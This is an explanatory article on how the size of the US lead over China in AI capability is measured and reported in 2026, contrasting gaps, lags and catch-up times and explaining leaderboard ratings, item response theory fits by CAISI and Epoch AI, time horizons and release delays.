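# Measuring and communicating the size of a lead in an AI race

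## Who is ahead of whom, and why the answers differ

An AI race is a competition between states, or between companies, to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals. The lead is how far one party is ahead. Officials, companies and journalists mostly use the word for the United States' lead over China, and in 2026 they gave its size in percent, points on a rating scale and months. The estimates in months ranged from two to nine.

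The size of the lead matters because people use it to argue both for speed and for caution. When President Donald Trump put off signing an order on AI, he said he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead", according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask whether American companies could slow down to work on safety without Chinese companies catching up. A larger lead would leave more time for that work.

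### The parties

The states in question are the United States and China. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" (Ostrovsky, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, 2026). Top Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). But companies build nearly all of the leading systems, so "the US lead" means the lead of a few American companies over a larger number of Chinese ones.

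*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the top of the American field as largely a contest among Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). It also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as model makers. The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, began at Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and Alibaba makes Qwen. ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own models. Gul thinks that a single Chinese company may never beat the Americans on every measure, and that different companies may instead pull ahead in different abilities, as ByteDance has in AI video.

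The size of the American lead over China depends on which model represents China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, includes two comparisons from the same leaderboard. In the comparison of countries, the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39. The comparison of selected companies omits ByteDance, so the top Chinese company is Alibaba, with 1,449 points, and the difference is 54.

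The rankings also change quickly. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. ABC News reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI and other American companies had released newer models. The American companies are competing with one another as well as with China. On Stanford's figures, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, and 22 points is more than half the gap between the United States and China.

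People disagree about the goal of the AI race. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, names several possibilities: using AI throughout the economy, building robots, or creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like abilities in all areas. A country can be ahead on one of these goals and behind on another. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, cites Stanford data showing that China has installed more than 295,000 industrial robots, compared with 34,200 in the United States. The disputed figures for the US lead concern only the capability of AI models, mainly language models.

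### Models, benchmarks and computing power

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training it on data. A large language model works mainly with text and computer code. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, so an unchanged model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by autumn.

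An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The maker of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets customers use the model over the internet. The research organisation Epoch AI reported that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. This figure doesn't measure how far China is behind America, although American companies have mostly built closed models and Chinese companies have released many open-weight ones. OpenAI, which is American, has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba, which is Chinese, offers its Qwen3-Max only as a closed model.

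Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, while PortBench requires a model to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Some benchmarks are public, so a developer may train a model on the questions that testers later use, which inflates its score.

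Computing power, or compute, means the chips that companies use to train and run models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Ostrovsky that compute was "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was these bans and had never been money.

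The United States' lead in compute is larger and less disputed than its lead in models. Dan Wang, who writes on China, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's in *America and China*, a November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay, and says the difference is still growing. But compute is an input, so a lead in it need not produce an equal lead in capability. Chinese engineers work on getting more out of fewer chips, and some developers use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Heim expects that the difference between American and Chinese models would be bigger without distillation.

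### The figures published in 2026

These are the main published figures for the US lead over China, in order of date.

- By January, Epoch AI: Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.
- In April, Stanford HAI: the best American model led by 2.7 percent as of March, and the gap had "effectively closed".
- On 14 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.
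- On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026): about eight months.
- In July, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial information company Bloomberg: 6 percent for June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October its figure was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
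- On 9 October, Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University: two to three months, in the same China Daily article.
- On 12 November, Dan Wang: six to nine months, in Freedom Frequency.
- On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*: Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

Epoch AI, Stanford HAI, CAISI and Wang published their own estimates, while others are reported second hand. Bessent spoke at a Wall Street Journal event, and "three to six months" is the reporter's paraphrase. The two news reports of Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate differ slightly on the earlier gap. ChinaTechNews.com gave it as an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, and China Daily gave it as 15 percent "earlier this year", which makes the fall look steeper.

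The argument continued at the end of the year. On 28 November Gul wrote that much of the commentary was about whether to measure the gap in weeks or months. On 1 December tilmanr and Schaeffer, who gave no new figure, argued that people should be estimating how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

### Why the figures differ

The answers differ partly because they compare different things. Stanford HAI compared one American model with one Chinese model in a single month. CAISI's headline figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it found to perform about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Epoch AI's figure of seven months is an average over three years, including the 14-month maximum, so it does not give the gap on any particular date.

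All three compared models that companies had already released or offered to customers. The released lead is the difference between each side's best models of this kind. The internal lead is the difference between the best models each side has, whether or not the public can use them. Outsiders have little way to test the internal lead, so Heim's remark to Ostrovsky applies: "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have." The two leads can differ widely. In the appearance where he gave his range of three to six months, Bessent also praised Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was then giving only to a few chosen organisations. He did not explain whether his range took Mythos into account.

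Stanford and CAISI also measured different things. Stanford's 2.7 percent, calculated from points on a leaderboard, is a gap, the difference between two parties' scores on the same scale on the same day. CAISI's eight months is a lag, how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If scores on a scale rise slowly, a small gap can go with a long lag, so both figures could be correct.

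Catch-up time is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it can differ from the lag. Bessent put the Americans only three to six months ahead, but he also said that after a jump like the one to Mythos "it's very difficult to catch up", which implies a catch-up time well beyond six months. A newspaper reader who sees "six months ahead" can't tell whether the speaker means the lag or the catch-up time.

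The estimates also rest on different evidence. The leaderboard that Stanford HAI used, Arena, ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. CAISI ran benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and combined the results with a statistical method from educational and psychological testing. It inferred the eight-month gap from how many tasks each model solved. The choice of benchmarks made a large difference. CAISI noted that on DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were only two months old. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and included tests that are not public, which is some reason to prefer the eight-month estimate.

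Bessent was answering a question at a public event. Zhang was describing how far China had come since DeepSeek's breakthrough, and he equated two to three months with one generation of models. Wang states his range at the start of an essay about how the two countries are governed. Any of them may be right, but none was reporting his own measurements, and readers cannot check the ranges as they could check a table of scores.

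These people and organisations also have a stake in the race. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST describes the centre as part of its effort "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". DeepSeek has products to promote. Wang's essay urges Americans to overcome their fears of AI so that their country can pull further ahead. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, and its article carried the two smallest recent estimates of the American lead. But it also quoted Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese research academy, on his country's weaknesses in harder reasoning and in the use of software tools. A speaker's interest is therefore a reason to look at the evidence, but it does not by itself show which way the figure is wrong.

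### From evidence to decision

An estimate of the lead usually starts with scores from testers or voters. An analyst turns the scores into a figure, such as a gap of 2.7 percent or a lag of eight months. Someone then reports the figure to officials or the public, who form a belief about who is ahead and by how much. Governments and companies make decisions with that belief in mind.

Details can be lost at any of these points. Stanford HAI's estimate was 39 points on one leaderboard in March 2026. The institute wrote in its summary that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", and the headline of Rogelberg's article used "nearly erased" without "appears". China Daily was still citing the 2.7 percent figure in October, with its date, after companies in both countries had released several newer models.

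Sometimes speakers drop the number altogether. In late May, about six weeks after putting the lead at three to six months, Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", as IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reported. He gave no unit, so listeners could not tell whether he had revised his estimate or was describing the same few months in stronger words. *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast on US–China relations from the think tank Brookings, replayed the remark in June. Bessent had already drawn a policy conclusion from the lead in May, when he said he did not think Washington and Beijing would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

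## Scores, percentages and months as measures of a lead

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the size of the lead, because turning a difference in scores into a percentage requires a zero point, and turning it into months requires a rate of improvement. Figures are often published without the zero point or the rate.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Suppose a test places all models on one scale. Let L(t) be the best score among the leader's models at time t, and F(t) the best score among the follower's. The gap, in points, is then:

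gap = L(t) − F(t)

The lag is the number of months that solves this equation:

L(t − lag) = F(t)

The catch-up time is the number of months that solves a different one:

F(t + catch-up time) = L(t)

Anyone with a record of dated scores can calculate the lag, but the catch-up time depends on scores the follower does not have yet.

When both sides improve at steady speeds, the lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed, and the catch-up time is the gap divided by the follower's speed. A follower that is 8 points behind and gains half a point a month therefore needs 16 months to reach the leader's present level. Its lag is 4 months if the leader has been gaining two points a month, but 16 months if the leader has been gaining half a point. The follower will still be behind when it reaches the leader's present level, because the leader will have improved in the meantime. If the leader gains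 one point a month, the gap will by then have doubled to 16 points.

Real scores can also give different leads in months for the same gap in points. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best American model at the end of December 2025 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 154.0. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, had 145.3, so the gap was 8.7 points. The first American model to score above 145.3 was OpenAI's o3, which dates from 16 April, so the lag was eight and a half months. The best Chinese score had risen by about six points since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January, or roughly half a point a month. At that rate, Chinese developers would have needed almost 17 months to reach 154.0.

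The results depend on the dates chosen. Nearly all of the Chinese gain had come by 25 July, when Alibaba released an earlier Qwen model that also scored 145.3. Measuring the speed from January to July gives one point a month and a catch-up time of nine months. On 25 July itself, the lag was only a little over three months, the age of o3 at the time. It then grew by a day every day until the end of the year, because no Chinese developer did noticeably better. A lag drops whenever the follower releases a better model and climbs between releases, so people can make it look small or large by choosing when to quote it. The months in this example are also rough, because Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.5 to 152.5.

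### What 2.7 percent means

Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 percent is the 39-point difference on the Arena leaderboard divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. Dividing by the American model's rating would give 2.6 percent. Stanford HAI seems to have used both methods in the same chapter. It gives the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one as 3.4 percent in the text, which is the result of dividing by the lower rating, and as 3.3 percent in the summary, which is the result of dividing by the higher one.

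The larger problem is that these ratings have no true zero. Arena's ratings resemble those of chess players, where only the difference between two ratings carries information. If d is the difference, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win, leaving ties aside, is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On this scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 39 points to about 56 percent of the votes. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the expected votes would stay the same, but the American lead would become 8.4 percent. If it added 1,000 points, the lead would become 1.6 percent. Like calendar years, the ratings have an arbitrary starting point, and it would be odd to describe 2026 as 1.3 percent later than 2000 rather than 26 years later.

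The share of votes is a better way to express the change over time. Arena (2026) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 29 points in May 2026, down from 278 three years earlier, so the leader's expected share of votes had fallen from 83 percent to 54 percent. Fortune (2026) gave a wider starting gap, with the top American model above 1,300 points in May 2023 and the top Chinese one below 1,000. On either account, people who compared the models' answers had almost no preference by 2026.

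The models have converged on what Arena measures, but votes may be a poor guide to how well they do difficult work. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters will split between them even if one is much better at harder problems. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that models may rank high partly because they have been adapted to Arena.

Very small differences in rating can lead to disagreement about who is ahead. Stanford HAI wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek had briefly surpassed the best American systems. But Arena wrote that the United States had never lost first place. In Stanford HAI's figures for February 2025, the American model leads by 1,405 points to 1,400, which corresponds to 50.7 percent of votes and is a tie for most purposes.

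Journalists have also compared the 2.7 percent with figures of a different kind. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores and the newer one is a ratio of leaderboard ratings, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. The Arena ratings for both dates support the claim that the gap shrank, but not the size of the reported drop.

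Bloomberg Intelligence's later figures, 6 percent for June and around 3 percent by October, are harder to interpret because the news reports describe a performance gap without giving a formula for it. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* mentions two Chinese entries in the rankings of LiveBench, a set of language-model tests, but doesn't connect them to the percentage. The latest fall followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily.

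The meaning of these percentages depends on how they were calculated. If they were ratios of Arena-style ratings, a 6 percent lead would be about 90 points, and the leader would win about 62 percent of votes. If they were differences in the share of tasks solved, a fall from 6 to 3 could hide a growing advantage. Suppose the leader first solves 90 percent of the tasks and the follower 84 percent, and later they solve 97 and 94 percent. The gap has halved, but the follower used to fail 1.6 times as often as the leader and now fails twice as often. Without knowing the method, readers can learn from the Bloomberg series that China is judged to be gaining, but not much about the size of the remaining gap.

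### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The same difference in ability can produce very different gaps on different tests. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 95 percent of tasks has odds of 19 to 1. On a rating scale fitted to test results, a 400-point lead might mean ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the leader is rated 1,260 and the follower 800, the 460-point difference makes the leader's odds about 14 times the follower's, because 10 to the power of 460/400 is 14.1.

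| Leader solves | Follower solves | Gap in percentage points | Follower's failures for each failure by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 57% | 38 | 8.5 |
| 99.5% | 93% | 6 | 13 |

The gap between the two models' success rates is small on very hard tasks, where both mostly fail, and on very easy ones, where both mostly succeed. A press release that reported the last row as "93 percent against 99.5 percent" would make the models sound nearly equal. A company that wanted to leave the model working unattended would care more that the follower's model fails 13 times as often.

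As models improve, their scores on a fixed benchmark move down the table. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, rose from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a year. As scores approach 100 percent, the gap between leading models will shrink even if the difference in their abilities stays the same. On a new and difficult benchmark, the gap widens at first. In the table, it grows from 5 points to 43 as the leader goes from solving 5 percent of the tasks to half, with no change in the two models' relative strength.

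The table assumes that the leader has the same advantage in odds on all tasks, but the abilities of actual models vary more from task to task. Stanford HAI notes that one Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test was right only 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people. A follower can be far behind the leader in one kind of work and level with it in another, and a single rating averages over the two.

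### When progress speeds up

A lag measured in months is slow to reflect a change in the leader's speed. Suppose both sides gain one point a month and the follower is eight points behind, so its lag is eight months. The leader then doubles its speed and the follower does not. Over the next eight months the gap grows from 8 points to 16, but the lag stays at eight months because the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up. Only then does the lag begin to grow. A newspaper that reported "eight months behind" throughout this period would be accurate, but its readers would not learn that the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, at the follower's own speed, had gone from 8 months to 16.

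*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, November 2026) describes a change of speed at OpenAI much sharper than a doubling. Cotra and Denain work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI had published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

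A rival seven months behind OpenAI in pretraining would have trailed by 0.013 at the old speed and would trail by 0.091 at the new one, so the gap that a seven-month lag represents can change this much within a year. These figures cover only OpenAI's models and don't measure how far behind any Chinese company is.

The faster pace may not last. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was making up for lost time. If so, extrapolating from the steep part of the curve would exaggerate OpenAI's speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

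Measures of what finished models can do had shown a smaller acceleration earlier. Epoch AI found that growth in its index rose by 90 percent in April 2024. But when Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four different measures, it found none in one based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. In late 2026, the user nostalgebraist argued on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, that OpenAI had roughly doubled its speed in 2024 and Anthropic had done so in late 2025. This difference in timing matters for a lead because a follower may make the same change later. In the example above, if the follower doubled its speed after eight months, the lag would stay at eight months and the gap would stop growing at 16 points.

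METR also measures progress by time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete with 50 percent reliability. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead can do tasks twice as long as the follower's. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, a leader seven months ahead could do tasks four times as long.

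Time horizon estimates are too imprecise to measure a lead of only a few months. After METR added more tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a factor of 2.3 equals more than eight months of progress. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

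### Whether capability has a scale

A gap that grows from 8 points to 16 has doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much ability as a point lower down. Critics argued in 2026 that no existing measure of general AI capability meets this condition. Scores can rank models, but the size of the gaps between them depends on which measure is used.

The argument depends on the flaws in each measure. The share of tasks solved depends on how hard the tasks are, as the table shows. A rating predicts votes or wins, but a model that wins ten times as often as it loses is not necessarily ten times as capable at anything else. Indexes that combine benchmarks depend on an assumed curve relating ability to success, and a different curve may fit the same results while making some gaps larger and others smaller. Benchmark writers also target the abilities of current models. When reasoning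 models appeared in 2024, for example, many of the new tests were in mathematics and coding, where those models were strong. Some of the acceleration in the indexes could therefore come from the choice of tests.

Loss and time horizon have natural units, but it is unclear how either relates to general ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. The measures disagreed in the opposite way in 2026, when METR observed that OpenAI's loss had broken from its earlier trend but Epoch AI's index and METR's own had not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's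 tentative explanation is that some models gain more than others from producing longer outputs.

Whether a lead in time horizon has grown can depend on whether it is measured in hours or in doublings. If the leader's time horizon rises from four hours to sixteen while the follower's rises from two to eight, the lead grows from two hours to eight but is still one doubling. Each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, so if hours measured capability directly, a single new version of a model could count for more than the whole previous history of AI. Plotting the number of doublings instead shows steady progress.

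In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a common scale for comparing developers. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a large body of data. Better prediction would then be close to the source of all the other abilities. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into units differently and train on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare.

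A better reply to the objection about the y-axis is that a lag can be measured without assuming that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. The lag is the time since the leader first matched the follower's present score. Squaring every score, or taking its logarithm, does not change that date because the models stay in the same order. The objection is therefore a serious problem for claims that a gap has doubled or shrunk to 3 percent, but much less of a problem for a claim that one side is eight months behind.

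This defence has limits, since the order can change from one set of tests to another, as the eight-month and two-month figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. The objection also still applies to forecasts of the catch-up time, because they extend a line on some scale. Suppose a follower's time horizon has grown from one hour to two in six months, and the leader's is eight hours. The follower needs three more years to reach eight hours if it keeps gaining an hour every six months, but only one year if it keeps doubling, and both forecasts fit the same two measurements.

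### Released and internal leads

Most published lags compare the release dates of models, but a company has a model for some time before the public does. The internal lag, which compares the dates when each side first had a given capability, follows from the released lag and the two delays:

internal lag = released lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it three months later, in April. The follower finishes an equally capable model in October and releases it one month later, in November. The released lag runs from April to November, which is seven months. The internal lag runs from January to October, which is 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 months. If both companies waited equally long to release, the two lags would be the same.

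A few months of uncertainty about the delays makes a large difference to the estimated internal lag. If the released lag is 7 months, the leader's delay is 0 to 6 months and the follower's is 0 to 3 months, the internal lag could be anywhere from 4 to 13 months. The release date can also be ambiguous. When Anthropic gave Mythos to a few chosen organisations but not to the public, an analyst could reasonably have counted the delay as over or as still running.

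There is good evidence that unreleased models can be ahead of released ones, but very little about the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss included an internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fitted lines. Mowshowitz notes a further gap on that chart between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. The chart shows a difference in pretraining at one American company, but not the length of the delay in months.

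In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) gives a rough estimate in units of time. On a METR chart of Anthropic's models, dprkay noticed two internal models that shared dates with public ones. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the chart's rate of 29 points a year. But dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, so the three weeks measure the difference between two versions, not how long Anthropic waited before release. At the same rate, a three-month delay would correspond to about seven points.

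METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the public only part of the basis for its findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The main conclusion remained. As *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At a faster pace, each month of release delay represents a larger difference in capability. But the formula also requires the release delays of Chinese companies, which a study of Anthropic cannot provide.

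## Estimating a lag from test results

Estimating a lag requires dated scores for both sides on one scale, and no single benchmark supplies them for long. New models soon solve nearly all of an old test, older models solve almost none of a new one, and testers rarely give every model the same tests. CAISI and Epoch AI get around this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. IRT estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale.

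Both organisations follow the same steps. They choose benchmarks, run the models under conditions as equal as possible (or collect other testers' results), and fit abilities and difficulties to the scores. They then trace the best ability each side had reached by each date and read off the lag.

### Choosing and running the tests

For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the share of tasks solved by V4 Pro and by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

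| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
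| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |

Most of the difference comes from three benchmarks: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4 Pro trails by 33 to 39 percentage points on these and by 7 or less on the other six. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public. CAISI wrote PortBench and compiled CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking challenges on a platform at Arizona State University. It gave V4 Pro only some of these challenges and estimated the score on the full set.

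Equal conditions are hard to define for models that work differently. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. For tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software, it put every model into the same agent program, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. It also gave each model the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The budget was one million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Tokens that the model wrote counted much more toward the budget than tokens that it read.

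### Fitting abilities and difficulties

CAISI uses the simplest form of IRT, the one-parameter logistic model. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the probability that the model solves the task is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of solved and failed tasks. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models took both tests. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to build the scale in its DeepSeek evaluation. It weighted fields equally, and benchmarks equally within each field, so among V4 Pro's nine results, ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three mathematics competitions combined.

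CAISI publishes the abilities as ratings on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. The earlier example of easy and hard tasks used the ratings of V4 Pro (800) and GPT-5.5 (1,260). That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

That ratio looks too large for the percentages in the table. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, a score of 71 percent represents only about five times the odds of a score of 32 percent. One reason for the difference is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks had a difficulty of 400 and the other half 1,660, both models would solve most of the easy tasks and few of the hard ones. Their overall scores would be 54 and 46 percent, even though GPT-5.5 had 14 times the odds of solving each task.

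Epoch AI fits scores on whole benchmarks, so it has to allow for this mixing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × [C_m − D_b])

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which CAISI's formula does not include. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, explains that the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When they vary widely, the slope is shallow, so scores rise slowly as models improve.

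The steeper a test's slope, the smaller the gap in capability that a given difference in scores represents. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's index, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. If one model scores 48 percent and another 72, the formula puts them 5 index points apart on ARC-AGI and 13 apart on WeirdML.

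Apart from its weights for fields and benchmarks, CAISI's version gives the same ability estimate to any two models that solve the same number of tasks on the same tests, regardless of which tasks they solve. In Epoch AI's version, a benchmark that sharply separates models near its own level of difficulty has more influence on the estimates for those models. But this version has more quantities to estimate, and the data are sparse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

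Neither scale has a natural zero, and Arena's ratings don't either. The size of a point on Epoch AI's scale is also arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition. It now estimates a range of plausible values for each other model and publishes the average with a 90 percent interval.

### Reading off the months

CAISI defines a frontier model as one with higher ability than any earlier model from the same country. It draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, starting from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines. An analyst can also estimate the lag by finding the older American model that matches a new Chinese one. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 to estimate its lag at eight months, and it estimated that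 the usual lag between the two frontiers was about the same.

The next full evaluation gave a shorter lag. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the lag was about six months. On CAISI's separate scale for cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag in that area was about four months.

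The fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI had changed the tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the July estimate excluded ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed by 33 percentage points, and included ExploitBench, a new test of writing attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser. On the benchmarks with CAISI results for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 was only slightly better than V4 Pro. It scored 75 percent to V4 Pro's 74 on SWE-bench Verified, and 42 to V4 Pro's 44 on PortBench. Yet the matching American model was four months newer, GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. At least part of that difference probably comes from the choice of tests.

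Epoch AI calculates its lag directly from test scores rather than from trend lines. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the leading American model was last at or below that score. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. This method produced the seven-month average for 2023 to 2025. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

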